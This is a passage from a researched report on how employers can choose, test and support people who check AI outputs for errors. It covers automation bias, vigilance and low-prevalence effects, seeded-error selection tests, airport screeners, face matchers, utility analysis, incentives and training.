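The two groups did equally well when the advice was right, and both rarely clicked to check correct recommendations, so the low-activity group was not simply more suspicious. But it checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often as the other group. People can check selectively like this only if a recommendation seems odd to them *before* they check it. The low-activity group had presumably looked at the map and formed at least a rough answer of their own, as the claims officer does with the £4,000.

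An employer would hope to find this pattern, because it looks like higher sensitivity. In most of the trust studies, by contrast, wary people rejected more of everything.

The genetic part of the finding deserves much less confidence. Judging by the published test statistic, the groups differed by about 0.7 standard deviations when the advice was wrong, which is implausibly large for one gene. Small studies of single genes have often produced striking results that later failed to replicate. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that meta-analyses found only weak and inconsistent links between working memory and COMT, another gene that affects dopamine. They also call for replication of their own result, preferably in a larger sample, before anyone uses it to select people.

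Even if the result is right, it compares groups from opposite ends of the range, and most people fall between them. Parasuraman and colleagues also did not test the participants' working memory, so they could not check whether it explains the difference. An employer should ignore the gene but borrow the study's idea of observing whether candidates check the right recommendations.

### Long runs of correct outputs

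In the gene study, the aid was wrong in one round out of five. An overseer of a good AI system may see one error in a hundred outputs, or fewer. When errors are this rare, two well-known effects make them harder to catch.

The **vigilance decrement** is the tendency to miss more rare events the longer one watches for them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s with a task modelled on radar work. People watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and had to report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed noticeably more of these double jumps after the first half hour.

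The **low-prevalence effect** is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets, such as errors, when they are rare. It can occur even in short sessions. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Overseers can miss rare errors without being lazy or tired. A slightly odd recommendation is quite likely to be an error if one output in five is wrong, but it is probably harmless if only one in a hundred is. A sensible overseer will therefore want more evidence before rejecting an output when errors are rare. The table shows the share of errors that an ideal overseer would catch if a miss does as much harm as 19 false alarms and the overseer always uses the threshold that minimizes expected harm.

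| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors caught with a d′ of 2.0 | Errors caught with a d′ of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 97% |
| 5% | 84% | 89% |
| 1% | 57% | 72% |

When errors are rare, even an ideal overseer misses many of them. Real overseers may do worse, because every false alarm annoys them but they seldom learn about the errors they missed.

Higher sensitivity raises the share of errors caught slightly when errors are common and substantially when they are rare. As AI systems improve, choosing overseers by ability could therefore raise that share by more, but it would stop fewer additional errors because there are fewer to catch. Out of 1,000 outputs, the more sensitive overseer would stop about 2.7 additional errors when 5% are wrong and about 1.5 when 1% are wrong. Whether that is worth the cost of testing depends on how bad each error is.

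### Whether any trait protects people

The correlations with monitoring in the Air Force meta-analysis do not show that any trait prevents the vigilance decrement. Suppose one overseer's detection rate falls from 90% to 75% over an afternoon and another's falls from 80% to 65%. The first overseer is better throughout, and a test that predicts this is useful, but both decline by 15 percentage points. To show that a trait protects people from the decrement, researchers would have to find that high scorers decline less than low scorers.

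Working memory capacity is a reasonable candidate for predicting who will do well at monitoring. Unsworth and Robison (2020) ran four experiments, reported in *Working Memory Capacity and Sustained Attention*, that measured how quickly people reacted to a signal after a wait. People with lower capacity had slower reactions on their slowest trials, but only when the wait was long or unpredictable. Unsworth and Robison think that people with greater capacity are better at keeping themselves alert without outside prompts.

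This fits the needs of oversight quite well, since an overseer has to stay ready without knowing when the next error will come. But the experiments measured how quickly people responded to a signal, and a half-second delay doesn't matter in a claims officer's work. The results don't establish that the same people would notice a wrong figure after two hours of correct ones.

How people deal with a tedious task may matter about as much as ability. Brady and colleagues found that monitoring performance correlated at .34 with a tendency to concentrate on solving the problem and at −.33 with a tendency to avoid or ignore it. But if people described their coping after the task, those who had done badly may just have been admitting that they stopped trying.

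Boredom is hard to study because most experiments are too short to produce much of it. Brady and colleagues cite one that kept people waiting for hours, in which participants were more distracted and reacted more slowly. They also report that pilots often turn down the level of automation to stay engaged when they have little to do. Pilots still find this necessary even though they have passed demanding selection tests.

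The design of a task also matters for situation awareness, which is an operator's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that situation awareness was more strongly associated with the type of task than with any other factor examined. People with better situation awareness performed moderately better.

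### From displays to text, code and advice

Somebody checking AI text can usually reread it, take a break or write down a figure, whereas a radar operator who looks away for a moment may miss a signal for good. Momentary lapses should therefore do less damage when checking text, and taking notes can replace some use of working memory. Time pressure would remove much of this advantage, and an employer who gives each overseer 200 documents a day recreates the pressure of the ten-second limit in the gene study.

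The low-prevalence effect is more likely to carry over. In the search for tools, the pictures also stayed in view until people answered, and people still gave up too early. A lawyer who has found nothing wrong in 50 AI-drafted contracts may likewise read the next one less thoroughly.

Reading also depends on attention. Burgoyne (2025) cites a study by McVay and Kane in which students with better attentional control had fewer unrelated thoughts while reading and understood the passage better. Working memory probably helps when the evidence of an error is spread out. For example, a report may give a patient's kidney function on page 2 and recommend an unsuitable drug on page 6, or a program may change a variable 200 lines before the change causes a fault. Working memory would be much less help to someone trying to spot an invented citation.

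Reasoning ability may become more important as AI systems improve. Brady and colleagues expected future systems to make fewer but more complex errors, which are harder to detect and understand. The aid in the gene study only named two units, whereas a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer. An overseer must then find the flaw in the argument as well as remember their own conclusion. Better reasoners followed wrong answers less often in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but we can infer little from a few short puzzles about how well someone would review files for a whole afternoon.

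Recent work on simpler aids at least suggests that people notice when a suggestion contradicts what they see. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students sort shapes into two categories, sometimes with suggestions from an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. The students took longer to respond when a suggestion was wrong, as one would expect if they had noticed the contradiction.

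Zhang and colleagues did not measure working memory or any other trait. They also excluded four of the 36 students from the analysis because those four got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the more reliable aid was wrong. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the four were not engaged in the task. An employer would call it over-reliance, and a selection test ought to identify people who show it.

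Ability tests might be a poor way to choose people for monitoring work if people monitor poorly because of effort rather than capacity. Brady and colleagues suggest trying tests of monitoring and multitasking, which should predict performance well because they resemble the work more closely. As of 2020, little research had compared scores on such tests with performance on autonomous systems.

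## Testing candidates on the oversight task itself

An employer can test whether candidates catch an AI's errors by giving them some of its outputs, including some with known errors, and scoring what they accept and reject. This is a work-sample test, in which the candidate does a piece of the job. It measures reasoning, knowledge and willingness to check together, so the employer doesn't need to know how much each matters. Airports already choose baggage screeners in roughly this way, and they can compare test scores with records of job performance, which researchers studying traits cannot do.

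### Two probe questions

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used seeded errors, which they call probe questions, to find people who over-rely on AI. They had 147 online participants play doctors treating as many sick aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Each alien was a logic puzzle, solved by using symptoms and rules to choose a medicine. On ordinary questions, the AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the first ten minutes, every fourth question was a probe, on which the AI was always wrong.

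The researchers split the participants in half by how often they had copied wrong or second-best recommendations during those ten minutes. Answers to two probes put 92% of people in the correct half, compared with 50% by guessing. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, presumably because even careful people follow the AI when a question is hard.

Adding need for cognition, openness to new experiences, response time and overall reliance on the AI did not improve the 92%. An employer who has watched candidates check a few outputs may therefore learn little more from a questionnaire. Over-reliers scored lower on need for cognition in this experiment, but the difference was not significant in a second one with 526 people. There, they scored clearly lower on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider opinions other than one's own. This trait may deserve more research, but applicants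 could fake it just as easily.

The 92% is probably too high. The researchers seem to have counted the probes when they split people into halves, so the probes were partly predicting a result that included them. At the pace people worked, they probably saw fewer than ten bad recommendations in the ten minutes, about three of them probes. Sorting people into halves is also much easier than ranking them, which takes far more than two errors.

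In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues used the first two probes to decide what help each person would get. People likely to over-rely on the AI saw its recommendation only when the AI was certain, while the others nearly always saw it immediately. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate people were than the AI under this policy and three alternatives.

| Assistance after the two probes | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
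|---|---|---|---|
| The policy for the person's own group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| The policy for the other group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Recommendation always shown immediately | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Over-reliers gained 6 to 13 points from the policy designed for them, but there was no significant difference across all participants. Swaroop and colleagues also assumed that the AI was uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong. An organisation whose AI could detect its own mistakes this reliably would have little need for an overseer. The assumption partly explains the gain, because hiding uncertain recommendations meant hiding the wrong ones.

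### Comparing confidence with accuracy

People who know when they are likely to be wrong can look things up at the right moments. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, tried to identify such people. They asked 128 participants to guess whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation, and to say how confident they were in each guess. Participants learned after each guess whether they were right. Cau and Spano called participants well calibrated if their average confidence was within 5 percentage points of their accuracy. Only 11 participants were well calibrated, while 116 were overconfident and one was underconfident.

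An employer who required good calibration by this standard would reject nine out of ten applicants, some of them unfairly. With 20 questions and an accuracy of about 60%, a person's score has a standard error of about 11 points, so a perfectly calibrated person would fall outside the 5-point band more often than not.

It is also unclear whether calibration predicts good oversight. In a second experiment, Cau and Spano showed some people an AI's prediction after they had made their own. Overconfident people ended up with the wrong answer in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 11% of those where it was right. Their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.1, meaning they could barely tell good advice from bad. Cau and Spano left well-calibrated people out of this analysis because some of them had received no AI help or a different kind, which made some of the measures impossible to calculate.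 The data therefore don't show whether well-calibrated people would have done better.

People high in need for cognition rated their own accuracy higher than other people rated theirs, but they were no more accurate. Employers should probably discount what applicants say about their own thoroughness.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

An employer could also test how well candidates do the underlying task without AI and hire the best. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, examined how far people who do well alone also do well with AI. They reanalysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first three alone and then nine with a chatbot. Their statistical model adjusts for the difficulty of each question and estimates each person's ability alone and with AI.

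Ability alone and ability with AI correlated at .34. This is probably too low, because the correlation was .64 among people who answered six questions alone, which measures solo ability better. Even at .64, about 59% of the variation in ability with AI is unrelated to ability alone. The best solo performers are therefore likely to do well with AI, but an employer who never watches candidates use it will misjudge some of them.

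Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, because three questions give little information about any one person. Their measure also includes the skill of getting good answers out of a chatbot. People whose messages took account of what information the AI had did better when working with it, but not when working alone. A claims officer who receives finished recommendations and never writes a prompt has no use for that skill.

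Riedl and Weidmann's second dataset, from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, resembles oversight more closely. In the experiment, 1,621 people judged the tone of reviews or answered logic questions, and some saw an AI's recommendation but could not discuss it with the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its recommendation did worse than people who did not. In some of the tasks, people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement.

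Riedl and Weidmann point out that a person's accuracy with AI depends on how often the AI is wrong. This is another reason to score candidates separately on how many AI errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

### Airport X-ray screeners

Baggage screeners look for rare dangers in a long series of mostly harmless images, although they don't check a machine's decisions. The X-Ray Object Recognition Test shows candidates 256 images of bags for four seconds each. Half contain a gun or a knife, shown at various angles and hidden to varying degrees by other objects. Novices can take the test because everybody knows what guns and knives look like.

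*Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) reports that scores on the test correlated at .41 with performance at work among 86 screeners. The 95% confidence interval is about .22 to .57. The performance measure came from 17 months of threat image projection, a seeded-error programme that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' real bags. The measure took false alarms into account, so screeners could not score well by rejecting every bag.

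The 86 screeners seem to have already had the job when they took the test, so .41 is not strictly a measure of predictive validity. Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners hired using the test with 453 hired without it by the same employer. After about a year on the job, the first group did better on a different X-ray test, even though the others had between two and 26 years of experience. After adjustment for age and experience, selection method explained about 7% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of roughly .26. However, screeners were not randomly assigned to the groups, which may have differed in other ways, such as their initial training.

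The second test covers many kinds of prohibited items, including explosives and chemicals, and its scores correlated at .54 with job performance. Tests may predict better when they include more of the knowledge the job requires. But a novice who hasn't learned what a bomb looks like in an X-ray would fail this test, so it suits experienced applicants better.

Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) used a much shorter test in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*. Officers of the US Transportation Security Administration searched 72 simulated bags on a tablet, and those who did better were faster and more accurate at the checkpoint.

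Some of the researchers who produced these results have a commercial interest in them. Mitroff and colleagues disclosed in a 2017 conference version that two of the three researchers co-own a company that assesses security performance. Schwaninger is affiliated with CASRA, which offers the X-Ray Object Recognition Test on its page *Assessing the potential of future X-ray Screeners*. Their results are plausible, but independent replications would be more convincing.

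Planted images are a useful measure only if people who find them also find real weapons. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) compared screeners' hit rates on planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle prohibited items through security at a European airport. Screeners found the items in 79% of the tests. A screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a smuggled item, which would raise a 79% chance of finding it to about 85%.

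### Face matchers and the limits of experience

Passport officers who use face recognition software check an AI's output. The software compares an applicant's photo with a large database and returns the most similar faces, and the officer decides whether any of them is the applicant under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave this task to students in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using real passport photos and eight faces per search. The students were right about adult applicants only 45% of the time.

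White and colleagues then tested 24 passport officers who used the software daily and had been in the job for eight years on average. The officers did no better than untrained people. Long service apparently isn't enough, perhaps because officers rarely learn about the frauds they missed. Seven specialist examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate, but they had passed a different selection process and received more training, so it is unclear which of these helped.

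Individual passport officers differ a great deal in how accurately they match faces. In a related study, some officers made no mistakes when comparing photos with the people in front of them. According to Science Codex's *Passport study reveals vulnerability in photo-ID security checks*, the Australian Passport Office responded by giving recruits face-matching tests. UNSW Sydney's *Face off for best ID checkers* (2021) describes an updated test for finding people who can help prevent errors by face recognition software.

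A researcher quoted in Scimex's *How psychologists helped NSW Police find super-recognisers in its ranks* estimates that choosing people with exceptional face recognition ability could cut identification errors by more than 20%. But such people still got 20% of a difficult matching test wrong on average, and the best of them got 8% wrong.

A single test can also pick the wrong people. Bate and colleagues (2019) gave several face tests to 30 police officers and found that the top scorers on one test often differed from those with the best combined results. The officers best at finding a face that was present were not the best at noticing when it was absent, so an employer who counted only faces found would have chosen different officers from one who counted only false alarms.

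Experience protected radiologists more than it protected passport officers, but wrong AI suggestions still often misled very experienced radiologists. Expertise is essential for spotting errors that require knowledge of a particular fact, such as a wrong dosage. But an employer can test for this knowledge directly by asking candidates to find such errors, rather than inferring it from a job title or 20 years of service.

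### Raters of AI outputs

AI companies have also used work samples to choose people who rate outputs for training. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had candidates rank AI answers and flag sensitive content, then compared their judgments with the researchers' own. Researchers also graded the candidates' written answers to sensitive requests.

This screening may not have made raters more consistent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed about 77% of the time.

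Scoring people by how often they agree with the researchers makes sense for raters, whose job is partly to apply a company's preferences, but for overseers it would favor candidates who share the examiner's blind spots. Planting errors in the test material avoids this problem if nobody can reasonably dispute that they are errors. Crowdsourcing platforms commonly do something similar after hiring, by mixing questions with known answers into ordinary work.

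### How to build a seeded-error test

The employer should start with real outputs from the AI system that the overseer will check. The best errors to include are ones the system made and staff or customers found later. If there are too few, an expert can add errors to correct outputs, but should also make harmless edits to some of the others. Otherwise, candidates might spot the errors by a change in style.

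The insurer in the earlier example, whose policy pays at most £4,000 per incident after the customer has borne the first £500, could use four kinds of output:

| Output | Example | What the candidate's decision reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, easy to catch | The AI recommends paying £4,500 for a £5,000 loss, although the first page of the file gives the limit | Whether the candidate checks at all |
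| Wrong, hard to catch | The amount is right, but a repair invoice shows that the damage happened before the policy began | How well the candidate reads and combines information |
| Right, looks right | The AI recommends paying £1,500 for a £2,000 loss | Whether the candidate approves routine cases |
| Right, looks wrong | The AI recommends paying only £4,000 for a £9,000 loss | Whether the candidate rejects anything that looks odd |

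Test designers can easily forget to include correct outputs that look wrong, but without them a candidate who is merely suspicious looks like a good judge. As a similar precaution, the UK's test for airport screeners includes a section on recognising everyday items, according to QinetiQ's *National X-ray Competency Test*.

Existing staff should take the test first so the employer can find out how difficult each item is. An error that everybody or nobody catches doesn't help distinguish better candidates from worse ones. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate on planted images rose over four years, and the number of images needed for a reliability of .70 increased from 93 to 189 per screener. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

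Candidates should accept or reject each output and say what is wrong with any they reject. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants often rejected the AI's wrong ingredient and then chose another wrong one. A candidate who rejects the £4,500 payment because the customer's signature looks suspicious has not found the error. White and colleagues likewise counted a hit only when people picked the right face.

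The employer can then calculate sensitivity (d′) as before, and the rejection threshold as:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A value of 0 means that the candidate is as likely to miss an error as to reject a correct output. A candidate with a higher value needs more doubt before rejecting an output. Of the two overseers compared earlier, A has a threshold of 0, and B, the better judge, has a threshold of 0.9.

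To finish in reasonable time, a test must contain a much higher share of errors than the real work does. White and colleagues included a match in half of their searches for this reason, although matches are rare in real passport work. People reject more readily when they expect many errors, so a candidate's threshold in the test will probably differ from their threshold at work. The employer should therefore rank candidates mainly by sensitivity and treat the threshold as a rough guide to how someone will need managing.

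To check reliability, the employer can divide the items into two halves with the same mix of types and correlate candidates' scores on them. The correlation gives the reliability of a test half as long, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts this to the reliability of the whole test. Buser and colleagues found that the formula accurately predicted how reliability grew as they included more planted images, even though the images varied widely in difficulty.

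An employer should also compare the test scores of people it hires with how many seeded errors they later catch at work. The correlation may understate the test's value, because rejecting people who fail can narrow the range of ability among those hired. But in *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, screeners who had all passed a test before being hired varied about as much in visual ability as a mixed group of students.

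Test items must stay secret, because one applicant can describe them to the next. QinetiQ updates its images every year. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its images a year, but the researchers could not tell whether hit rates rose because screeners improved or because they recognised the images. An employer also has to supervise the test, or candidates can paste the outputs into another AI and ask it to find the mistakes. If overseers will have such a tool at work, every candidate should have the same one in the test.

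### Performance in the test and at work

Candidates who are given AI outputs to review know they are expected to find errors, so they will check more carefully than they would in their normal work. Their scores therefore show how well they can check when they try, and don't measure the usual performance that the organisation depends on.

Over-reliance is partly a lack of effort. In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, over-reliers reported less effort than other participants did. An applicant who wants the job can easily make an effort for an hour, so a test should be fairly good at identifying people who can't find the errors but much worse at identifying people who won't bother to look.

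Test scores can overstate performance at work. In the airport data, screeners had a higher hit rate on planted images than in the covert tests. Some planted images look artificial and are unrealistically easy, so the difference may not be due to the screeners knowing that the system was monitoring them. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Hit rates on the planted images still helped to predict who would find the smuggled items. An employer can use test scores to compare candidates but should not expect someone who catches 90% of the errors in a test to catch 90% at work.

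Changing the interface can also change how much people rely on the AI. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people classed as careful on the probes copied 41% of the AI's wrong recommendations when they got the assistance meant to suit them, but only 18% when they got a random mix of assistance. The researchers think people learned from the random mix to verify recommendations. Candidates should therefore take the test on the interface they will use at work.

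Candidates would behave more normally in a longer test with a realistic deadline and long runs of correct outputs, especially if the employer didn't reveal how many errors there were. A paid trial period would be better still, because the employer could mix seeded errors into real work without the new overseer knowing which outputs contained them. This isn't possible in every job, since, as Swaroop and colleagues note, a doctor will know if a patient is fake.

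## Choosing between screening, training and better working conditions

Even an accurate test does little for an employer who hires nearly every applicant, or whose applicants would all catch about the same number of errors. The employer could instead spend the money on training, a better interface or more time per case. To compare these options with screening, the employer needs to estimate how much screening would help.

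### What a test is worth

Personnel psychologists multiply three numbers:

gain in average performance = validity × mean standard score of those hired × spread in performance

The mean standard score is how far the new hires' average test score is above the average for all applicants, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires from the top down, the mean standard score depends only on the share of applicants hired. It is about 1.75 for one in ten, 1.40 for one in five and 0.80 for one in two. The spread is the standard deviation of performance among applicants. In an example from *Continuous and monetary utility*, an employer hires one applicant in five using a test with a validity of .35, which raises average performance by .35 × 1.40, or about half a standard deviation.

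Suppose an insurer is filling 20 oversight posts, and applicants vary in the share of AI errors they would catch, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. (These figures are invented.) The table shows how many percentage points the test would add to the team's average catch rate.

| Validity of the test | 200 applicants | 40 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| .15 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| .30 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
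| .50 | 13.2 | 6.0 |

If the average applicant would catch 60% of the errors, the top 20 of 200 applicants on a test with a validity of .30 would catch about 68% on average.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on how many errors there are and what each one costs. If each overseer meets 200 wrong outputs a year, the team would catch about 316 more of them. Testing 200 applicants at £50 each costs £10,000, or £32 per extra error caught in the first year. With only 40 applicants, the insurer would pay £2,000 to catch 144 more errors, or £14 each. Testing the other 160 applicants therefore catches a further 172 errors at £46 each, not counting the cost of attracting those applicants.

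Cabrera and Raju (2001), in *Utility Analysis*, describe the more usual approach, which puts a monetary value on the spread in job performance. A common rule of thumb sets it at 40% to 70% of the average salary. Supervisors can also estimate what good and average workers are worth, but their estimates differ widely. For overseers, it seems simpler to count errors and estimate what each one costs. Cabrera and Raju also warn that top scorers do not always accept the job, which reduces the gain.

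The insurer should repeat the calculation for correct outputs that overseers reject, because a test that merely selects people who are more suspicious would also raise the catch rate.

### Which validities are realistic

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises decades of research on how well selection methods predict overall job performance. Structured interviews predict it best, with an average validity of .42, followed by tests of job knowledge at .40. Validity is .33 for work samples and .31 for tests of general mental ability, though a later update lowers the latter figure to .23. It is .21 for conscientiousness questionnaires, .07 for years of experience and .06 for openness to experience, the broad trait closest to need for cognition.

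No single method reaches a validity of .50, so the bottom row of the table is ambitious. The figures are also averages, and validity varies a lot between settings. For mental ability, it is below .13 in about one setting in ten. These studies measured overall performance, but an overseer's main task is to catch errors, and mental ability may matter more for that. Sackett and colleagues conclude that job-specific measures tend to predict better than measures of general traits, which favours seeded-error tests over questionnaires.

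An employer can combine several tests. If they are unrelated to one another and the employer weights each by its validity, the squared validities add up:

R² = r₁² + r₂² + r₃²

The three traits are nearly unrelated, so the formula roughly applies. Suppose fluid intelligence has a validity of .30, need for cognition .15 and trust propensity .10, with low trust counting in the applicant's favour. Then R² is .1225 and R is .35. In the insurer's case, adding the two questionnaires to the intelligence test raises the gain from 7.9 points to 9.2. To reach an R of .50, three unrelated tests would each need a validity of about .29.

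The combined validity depends on how the scores are weighted, and *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* gives a general formula for any set of weights. If the insurer added the three standardised scores, the combined validity would be (.30 + .15 + .10) ÷ √3, or .32, hardly better than the reasoning test alone.

### Similar applicants and faked answers

The gain shrinks if applicants are more alike than the people in the study that produced the validity figure, which psychologists call range restriction. If professional training has left applicants varying only 60% as much in fluid intelligence as the people in the study, the validity falls from .30 to about .19, and the gain falls by 40%, from 7.9 points to 4.7.

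Researchers often correct published validities upward to estimate how well a test would predict performance in a group not already narrowed by selection. According to Sackett and colleagues, earlier reviews corrected too much. Those reviews took the correction from studies that tested applicants and applied it to studies that tested existing staff, which made up about 80% of the total and in which the range of scores is usually only slightly narrowed. This is largely why the estimate for mental ability was once .51. An employer who applied that figure to a uniform pool of specialists would overestimate the gain from testing, because the figure is too high and also assumes a more varied pool.

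Faked answers mainly affect the questionnaires. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which the same people scored moderately higher on personality tests as applicants than when little was at stake. In *Lying on the Dissection Table*, strong agreement with "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles that I must solve" was the best sign that someone was faking a high need-for-cognition score. AI makes faking easier, and Hogrefe's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Faking in Personality Assessment* cites surveys in which 29% to 38% of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to use it to help complete recruitment assessments.

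Psychologists disagree about how much faking lowers validity. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) found that personality tests consistently predicted performance better when little was at stake. *The "g" in Faking* (Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues, 2018) starts from earlier meta-analyses that found no loss, and suggests that cognitive ability helps people work out which answers the employer wants. If so, a faked questionnaire may still predict performance, but only because it has become a poor intelligence test, and an employer who already uses a good one would gain little from it. At worst, both of the insurer's questionnaires would become useless and the gain would fall back from 9.2 points to 7.9.

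### Paying people to be right

An overseer who cannot tell whether an output is right should escalate it. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people could always decline to answer, but they rarely did when they had access to an AI that was nearly always wrong.

Money helped only a little, and reminders seemed to matter. In one experiment, participants read only once, at the start, that right answers would earn them money and wrong ones would lose it. Those with access to AI declined 2% of the questions, compared with 1% when no money was at stake. In the next experiment, a reminder appeared with every question, and the rate rose from 2% to 8%. (The first experiment also asked people how confident they were, which may have encouraged guessing.)

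Money had a clearer effect on accuracy. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, people got 7% of the questions right without money at stake and 14% with it. People without the AI got 27% right either way. So the incentive probably made people less willing to copy the AI, since it could not have given them knowledge they lacked. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity". But the money recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice, and it barely reduced overconfidence. With AI available, average confidence was 76 out of 100 without money and 74 with it, compared with 30 and 38 without AI.

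Incentives combined with immediate feedback had a much larger effect in Shaw and Nave's third study, raising the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. The insurer would need a test with a validity of about .85 to gain the same 22 points by hiring one applicant in ten, and no selection method comes close to that. The comparison is rough, because the study used puzzles rather than insurance claims, and few overseers learn right away whether they were correct. Seeded errors could provide some of that feedback, since the employer knows the answer and can reveal it immediately.

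Employers also have options besides cash. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were accountable for their accuracy accepted fewer wrong recommendations from an automated aid. The payment rule in the film experiments also did not penalize declining, whereas an employer who counts every escalation against an overseer's productivity target does.

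### Changing when the AI's answer appears

Designers often suggest that overseers form their own view before they see the AI's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of this idea. Participants judged whether two photos showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer. They did this for 27% of the face pairs, presumably when they were unsure, and then followed the answer more readily than when it appeared automatically. In the second, 77 people always saw the answer and could request a score for how similar the faces were. They tended to request the score when they doubted the AI, and then followed the AI less, even when it was right. Neither design significantly changed overall accuracy.

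In the third experiment, 86 people first answered alone. If the AI's answer contradicted theirs, they saw it and could change their own. They also judged other pairs with the AI's answer visible from the start. The figures below are calculated from the shares of decisions that Kokje and colleagues report.

| | First answer, before any advice | AI's answer visible from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
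|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| Correct AI answers rejected | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| d′ | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Correct decisions | 88% | 92% | 93% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying the advice can reduce over-reliance but makes people reject more correct advice. But if we count every pair in the third experiment, including those where the person and the AI agreed from the start, people caught fewer of the AI's errors and rejected fewer of its correct answers. Their first answers contradicted 74% of the AI's errors, but they abandoned about one in six of these answers after learning that the AI disagreed. Overall accuracy rose because they also abandoned more than half of the first answers that contradicted correct advice.

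Sensitivity was about the same in all three columns, so the designs mostly changed how readily people rejected the AI's answers. An employer who mainly fears missed errors might do better to have one person answer without ever seeing the AI's answer, and send each disagreement to a second person. Even then, a quarter of the AI's errors would get through, because in those cases the first person made the same mistake.

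Answering first did not fully protect people who read X-rays from wrong AI feedback either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then revise. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, the designs that made people think first helped more, but people were still much less accurate than they were without AI.

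Answering first also takes time. If a claims officer has to work out every payment before seeing the AI's figure, the insurer saves little by using the AI.

### Training

Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, still did much worse when its advice was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 such physicians six fictitious cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice offered to half of the physicians on three of the cases. This group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's (95% interval 8 to 20). Since the advice on the other three cases had no inserted errors, the drop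 on the three affected cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial had no untrained group, so training may have prevented an even larger loss. But the trial does show that an employer cannot rely on a 20-hour course alone to solve the problem.

A change to the interface helped physicians who had already had such training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 of these physicians worked through six cases, three of which came with faulty advice. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case that was based on ratings from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is itself AI advice, so an overseer who relies on it will be misled whenever the other models miss the same error.

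Shorter training can raise scores on a questionnaire about AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model being trained, and afterwards scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on AI literacy than a control group. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. The study was about resistance to persuasion, so it doesn't show whether the training helps people find errors.

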